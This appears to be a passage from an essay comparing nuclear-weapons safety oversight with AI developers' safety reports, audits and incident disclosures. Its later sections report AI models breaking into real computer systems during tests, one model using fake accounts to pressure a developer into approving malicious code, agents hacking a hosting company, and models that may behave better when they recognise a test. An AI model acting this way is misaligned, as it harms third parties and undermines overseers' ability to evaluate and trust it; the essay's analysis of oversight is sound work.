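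By law, a chairperson can use most of the board's powers for one year without a quorum. That year ended at the end of January 2026, and the board could no longer make formal recommendations. Before he left, Summers delegated the authority to require reports, so the staff of about 110 could keep inspecting sites and asking questions. But some department officials began to argue that they did not have to answer certain requests because the board had no quorum. The DNFSB (2026) replied in a letter of 29 April that the secretary's duty to cooperate did not depend on a quorum.

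The letter also reprinted a 10 March memorandum from two senior officials, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the department's clean-up office. They told field office managers not to give the board draft standards or "executive deliberative information". Managers who thought a request might fall outside the board's authority were to withhold the information and send the request to headquarters and the lawyers.

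McConnell and Sosson gave several reasons. They said that the board advises but does not regulate, and that field offices had complained that its staff sometimes asked for more than the law allowed. They also said the department had to protect its security and the privacy of internal discussions by the president and the secretary.

They were right that the board only advises and that officials need to discuss drafts frankly. But Congress had already protected those discussions by forbidding the board to publish deliberative information it receives. The argument about jurisdiction is even weaker, because the law gives the board whatever access it "considers necessary" and the department cannot substitute its own view of what the board needs. McConnell and Sosson also cited the rule that excludes weapon safety from the board's work, but left out the next sentence of the law, which entitles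 the board to any weapon information it needs to do its work.

### Eight refusals

In January 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) told Congress that the Department of Energy had delayed some answers but not formally refused any request. In its next report, on 10 July, the board listed eight explicit refusals in six months and called its problems with access "the most significant in its history" (DNFSB, 2026).

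| What the board wanted | The department's response |
|---|---|
| To listen to NNSA's regular safety call with its sites | Only for NNSA staff and contractors |
| Safety and operations reports from the Nevada test site | Stopped, then resumed with passages about other facilities blacked out |
| Schedules for safety analyses in Nevada | Same deletions |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee | "Deliberative or pre-decisional" |
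| To observe meetings on planned repairs and upgrades | Pre-decisional, and mostly about other facilities |
| Expert reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at the Pantex plant | "Intended strictly for internal purposes" |
| To observe council meetings on subcritical experiments | Not invited, after an "internal review" |
| Schedules for those experiments | Beyond the board's mission |

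Inspectors can probably manage without a weekly summary if they can walk around the plant and question the staff. The refusal over the Pantex exemptions is much more serious, because the department has permanently excused two projects from basic nuclear safety requirements and will not show the board the technical reviews that justified this.

In a report to Congress in May, the Department of Energy (2026) described its cooperation more favourably. It said that it had given the board more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests during the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. But the board says the number of unmet requests began to grow in October, so these figures do not cover that increase. They also do not show whether the department provided the most important documents.

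### The testers at Pantex

The department has never formally refused the most worrying case, so it is not among the eight. Workers at Pantex, in Texas, assemble, repair and dismantle nuclear weapons. They use electrical testers to check some parts that keep a weapon safe. A faulty tester could send stray current into a weapon, the kind of danger that strong links and exclusion regions are meant to prevent. It could also indicate that a safety device works when it does not.

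Early in 2026 the board's staff began to review these testers and asked for 33 documents from Pantex, Sandia and NNSA headquarters. They met Pantex staff in January and Sandia staff in February. On 11 March, the day after the memorandum, NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. NNSA had not announced a decision by July, and the board told Congress that it had been unable to carry out the review.

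NNSA's argument is plausible, since a tester that checks a weapon's safety devices relates to weapon safety. But the board was asking about equipment that plant workers connect to nuclear explosives, not about the design of the weapon. Congress wrote in its report on a 1991 defence law that the board might need weapon information for its work and that the secretary was expected to provide it. If NNSA is right, the board is not allowed to examine a danger that involves both the safety of the plant and the safety of the weapon.

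Pantex also shows that a binding requirement does little when officials ignore it. After workers complained about the quality of safety components, the board investigated and sent the department 19 suggested improvements in October 2025. The board did not receive the response due on 15 April 2026, or the annual report on tritium safety at Savannah River due the same month.

The dispute was still unresolved in late November. *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (Arms Control Association, 2026), which announced a briefing with Connery on 12 November, said that the department was denying requests and that the White House had not nominated enough members. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on 23 November that the board still lacked full access in Nevada.

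### Secret reports in Britain

Britain's Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator is part of the Ministry of Defence, so it has better access than most outsiders but much less independence. It oversees defence nuclear work that is exempt from civilian regulation, including work at the Coulport depot in Scotland, where the Royal Navy stores Trident warheads.

For about a decade the ministry released the regulator's annual reports, which repeatedly warned of a shortage of qualified nuclear staff. In 2017 it began withholding them, citing national security. As with the American inspection grades, national security could justify deleting details about a particular base, but hardly withholding the regulator's overall judgement.

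At Coulport, journalists eventually got the records another way. The Scottish Environment Protection Agency monitors radioactive discharges from the depot, and in 2019 the Ferret, an investigative website, began trying to obtain its files. The agency withheld many of them on national security grounds. In June 2025 the Scottish Information Commissioner, David Hamilton, ordered it to release most of the files after finding that their release threatened reputations, not national security.

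The Ferret and the Guardian published the story that August. Water pipes at Coulport had burst repeatedly, and in 2019 one flooded an area where the Navy handles warheads. Water containing a little tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads, ran into Loch Long. The agency found the amount was too small to endanger health, but blamed the leak on poor maintenance. The ministry promised 23 improvements in 2020, and two more pipes burst in 2021.

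The environment agency had most of what it needed to check safety claims, but the public could not read its findings until the commissioner intervened. He did not work for the ministry or the agency, and he could order the release of documents. Using that power took six years to produce results, too late for the public to do anything about the bursts of 2021.

### Which condition fails first?

Access is usually the first condition to fail, because the builder controls it day to day. Removing the board's independence or its right to publish would take an act of Congress, but an official can quickly drop an inspector from a mailing list. In 2018 the department restricted the board's access while the board still had a quorum.

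The board lost its quorum in January 2025, which weakened its power to compel answers from the department. In February its staff stopped receiving the schedules for subcritical experiments. That summer the department missed deadlines to answer the board, and in 2026 it explicitly refused to. The timing does not prove that the lost quorum caused the refusals, but losing the quorum made them less risky for the department because the board could no longer respond with a formal recommendation. After the 2018 restrictions, Congress restored the board's access within two years, but it had not done so again by late November 2026.

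A board with poor access can still find things out, because its inspectors remain at the sites and its staff still publish reports. The DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) describes the refusals and also discloses that parts of a building where workers assemble nuclear experiments did not meet the standard for surviving an earthquake. Another staff report revealed two near misses in August at an underground waste store in New Mexico, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026). After a fire released radioactive material at Savannah River's laboratory on 28 October, the campaign group SRS Watch pointed out that the board had warned about fire suppression there.

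The refusals are also useful evidence, because the board must report them to Congress every six months, so legislators and reporters know which documents to ask for. But a refusal does not show that a plant is dangerous. In October 2025, before the explicit refusals began, Allison Bawden of GAO said that the auditors had seen no evidence that safety had declined while the board lacked a quorum, although she thought it rational to worry that it might.

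Inspectors can see a weak building or a near miss for themselves, but they have much more trouble checking decisions officials make on paper, such as a new safety standard that the board may not see until it is in force. The public knows that two projects at Pantex have permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules, but neither the public nor the board knows why NNSA's experts thought the exemptions were safe.

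## What this history implies for safety claims by AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI systems now publish safety claims and, like the weapons laboratories, hold most of the evidence. Researchers were comparing the two technologies well before these claims appeared. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern arms races, treaties, international agencies or the regulation of nuclear power. Few deal with nuclear weapon accidents, although Luke Muehlhauser used Schlosser's *Command and Control* in an online forum debate about AI.

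### What researchers have concluded about secrecy

Katja Grace (2015) studied Leo Szilard's attempts to stop physicists from publishing their work on fission and, according to Hatz, found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord (2022) was more sceptical of secrecy, because Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb programme despite its tight security. He concluded that rivals would stay close behind any AI developer, however secretive, so nobody should leave safety research until just before building a powerful system. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argued that secrecy can damage discussion inside an organisation and the trust that cooperation needs.

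Grace and Ord mainly asked whether secrecy keeps a technology from rivals. The history of weapon accidents is more relevant to Zaidi and Dafoe's point. Soviet spies obtained the design of an American bomb in 1945, yet decades later two of Sandia's leading safety engineers had still not seen the military's list of accidents.

Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private firms are building it, and that software is much harder to track than plutonium. Hatz replies that a comparison can still teach people what to avoid, even when the technologies differ. That argument supports using history as a warning, but it gives little reason to copy a nuclear institution. For safety claims, the useful comparison is between the organisations that make them, because an organisation can fail to pass on bad news or mistake luck for skill whether it builds bombs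 or software.

### What outside reviewers saw and the public did not

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first safety claim of this kind in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025), a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the claim and agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' abilities were limited.

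METR became harder to satisfy. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research, but METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The blog analysis *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that in August Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

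Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because they judged the models not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

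An AI model's limited ability protects people much as keeping the core out of a bomb once did, because safeguards hardly matter when the danger is absent. That protection ends when a more capable model arrives, just as it ended for bomber crews when sealed-pit weapons arrived. Readers who take "low risk" to mean that the safeguards are good would expect the risk to stay low for longer than METR's reasoning supports.

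Jurkovic and colleagues used an internal version of the report that included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

A second case followed in November. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it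 hid how close the figure was to two. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In both cases the public version was more reassuring. Two cases from one company do not establish a pattern, and Anthropic gave METR the material that exposed the difference. But even when every statement in a public report is accurate, its readers can come away more confident than people who have also seen what was left out.

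### What an uneventful record can hide

In the 1970s American officials took comfort from the fact that no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on a similar argument, that experience with the company's earlier models suggests severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones. It also draws on experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and on direct tests of the models. But the report lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with smaller models a poor guide. Even without such a change, a short run of harmless models, like 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion, can rule out only fairly high risks.

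A record also looks clean if nobody has searched it properly. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a partner's mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff gathering material to share with METR came across that set and found a fourth incident in it, a break-in that had happened in January.

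Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious and found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is far better evidence than the first search provided. But a Claude model was checking the work of other Claude models, so they may share blind spots, just as two switches can share a defect if their seals come from the same bad batch. Finding the four known incidents again shows that the method catches break-ins of that kind, but it is little evidence about misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

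Anthropic also disclosed in August that one of its classifiers, which automatically screen for dangerous uses, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* links this discovery to the company's less favourable view, in hindsight, of the risk that people would use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. During those months, the filter's lack of alarms was weak evidence that nobody was misusing the models.

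### How warnings get out

Peurifoy wrote to officials about the W69 and got no reply, and his warning reached the cabinet only because a senator happened to visit Sandia. AI researchers have reached lawmakers faster by publishing their warnings. In September 2026, Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and posted a letter on X. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that the letter drew more than 100 million views within days, and that three senators with very different views on AI then backed the same bill. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* covered a similar warning from one of Coxon's colleagues. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he was joining METR and argued that competition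 makes every leading company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided a worse incident partly by luck.

No law classifies an AI company's research as soon as it is created, so these people could speak more openly than Peurifoy could. But staff who know about a particular fault usually owe their employer confidentiality, which encourages them to warn in general terms, and the public cannot check a general warning such as an estimate of 10 percent. Fowler's secret letter of 1974 reached far fewer people, but it listed the weapons and what to do about each.

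California has tried to give AI developers' employees a way to raise specific warnings. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids the developers of the largest models to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger. The Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to act. The biggest developers must also offer an anonymous channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it, a requirement that would have obliged someone to respond to Peurifoy's warnings.

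The Act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not cover someone like Coxon, who worked on pre-training, the first main stage in building a model. It also gives no special protection to anyone who takes a warning to a newspaper, although newspaper stories did more than official letters to get the W69 off alert.

The same law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But losing control of a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The four break-ins that Anthropic found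 would probably not qualify. California's definition has the same weakness as the Pentagon's list of 32 accidents, which left out a rocket misfire because it did no harm. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will see only anonymised summaries.

A similar New York law, with a 72-hour deadline, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the Act. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought in September that Congress was unlikely to pass an AI safety law before the November election. One of the works that Hatz reviewed recommends deciding in advance which events developers have to report. The nuclear record suggests that the list should include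 near misses, because they show which barriers failed.

### What developers chose to disclose

The California law probably did not require Anthropic to report the break-ins, so its disclosures were largely voluntary. They became more candid over a few weeks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blamed poor operational security but also two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

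The first explanation resembles Bickelman's finding that the safety features of the Goldsboro bombs had "behaved in a normal manner". Both were partly true but drew attention away from the weakness that mattered. But the public waited 52 years to read Jones's harsher judgement of the Mark 39, and about six weeks to read Anthropic's harsher judgement.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what a test allowed. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, confirmed that this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026),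 the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Because the institute had already made the incident public, Anthropic's detailed account is weaker evidence of openness than its disclosure of the four incidents it found itself.

A company can also disclose an incident and still control what outsiders learn about it. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated, but OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited an investigation this way after a crash (Fortune, 2026).

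### The case for withholding details

AI developers have some good reasons to hold information back. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding this information protects Anthropic's business, but there is also a safety argument for it, since a published method for speeding up AI research would help careless developers too.

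Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder misbehaviour, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company did not name the affected organisations, because they had asked it not to and because naming them might expose weaknesses in their systems. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The Navy also had a security reason to keep quiet about the flaw in the Polaris A-3, but in both cases that reason no longer applies once the weakness is fixed.

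Critics accept that some details should stay private, but object to the company deciding which ones. Fortune called for a regulator with the power to investigate incidents and make companies hand over evidence. The nuclear record supports the critics' objection. Officials had sound reasons for protecting bomb designs, but they also used those reasons to withhold inspection grades and a two-page summary about ageing plutonium.

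METR's arrangement with Anthropic improves on a censored government file in one respect. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and to say whether its own conclusions depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of Stevens's history have no such guide to its deletions. Reading a description of the missing evidence is still not as good as seeing it, particularly since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

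### A proposal for AI audits

In January 2026 a large group of researchers proposed a more regular way for outsiders to see confidential evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors should check AI companies' safety and security claims, much as accountants check their finances. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

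They asked for five kinds of access. The examples show what an auditor might do with each.

| Access | What an auditor might look for |
|---|---|
| The inside of the model | Signs that it behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| The training process | Whether training rewarded the behaviour that the company says it prevents |
| Records of how the company divides its computing power | How much goes to safety research |
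| Governance records | Who received a warning and what they decided |
| Interviews with staff | Worries that nobody wrote down |

To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

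Brundage and colleagues defined four levels of assurance. They recommended the first for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The first level matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives auditors deeper access and relies less on the company's word. Only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. A determined company could therefore mislead an auditor today.

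The proposal deals well with access and skill. It also includes serious protections for independence: rules on financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a separate body to oversee the auditors. It is weaker on the power to compel an answer, because private auditors depend on a contract unless a government or an insurer requires the audit. Even the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has a legal right to information, still struggles to get it.

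In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access like that of an employee. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. It quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The ties have not silenced METR, which has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times. But the second objection is hard to answer, because an evaluator who can lose access has to consider how each criticism will be received. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of AI agents misbehaving and wants more access for serious incidents, so that outside experts can run the models involved and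 study their training data.

### How AI differs from the bomb

Governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies in fierce competition are building AI. Competition gives a company reason to release a model before it has finished checking it, and to call it safe. It also gives Benton another employer to go to, and rivals a motive to find one another's faults. Anyone can test an AI model once it is on sale, whereas the public could never test a hydrogen bomb. But the Freedom of Information Act, through which Schlosser obtained the memo on Goldsboro, does not apply to private companies. If an AI company suppresses a warning today, historians may have no archive in which to find it in fifty years.

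AI developers also have no equivalent of the Walske criteria. Anthropic rates risks as "low" or "very low", but nobody outside the company has agreed to numerical definitions of those terms. The one-in-a-million limit was never a measurement, but it gave Stevens a fixed standard to hold the Pentagon to for decades. An AI company can change its own standards, and Anthropic's August report revised two of its thresholds, including the one for automated research. Mowshowitz relays a critic's complaint that the company had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the changes as necessary flexibility. New evidence can be a good reason to move a threshold, but outsiders should be able to approve the change, or at least see the reasons for it, before a model reaches the old limit.

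More than a billion people use AI, whereas few people ever handle a nuclear weapon. If a billion people each made one request a day, and one request in a million went dangerously wrong, there would be a thousand dangerous failures a day. The same scale makes common faults much easier to find. A developer can also run a model millions of times and record every run, so it could carry out the three million trials that Sandia could never perform on a bomb. Claims about frequent, moderately harmful AI failures should therefore become much easier to check than claims about nuclear safety. Even millions of trials could still fail to reveal a catastrophe that requires an unusual combination of events.

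Models also change far faster than warheads, many of which are decades old. Brundage and colleagues warn that part of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July, nearly four months earlier. METR (2026) thinks assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing each model on its release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a first attempt at this, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. But a company can also withdraw or retrain a faulty model quickly if it still controls every copy, whereas the W69 warhead stayed on alert for more than 15 years after Sandia's warning.

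The hardest difference to deal with is that an AI system may recognise a test and behave better because of it. The metal in a weak link melts at the same temperature whether or not it is being tested. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one real task in a thousand, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. In 10,000 tests it would fail about once instead of ten times, and the developer would estimate the risk at a tenth of its true value. If the model recognised every test, even three million clean trials would not show how it behaves in real use.

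Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its own report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Both Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, and both saw newer models behave better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. More tests of the same kind cannot settle this, because both explanations predict good behaviour. Researchers would have to look inside the models for signs that they recognise a test, or compare their behaviour in tests with their behaviour in ordinary work. Both methods require evidence that the developers control.
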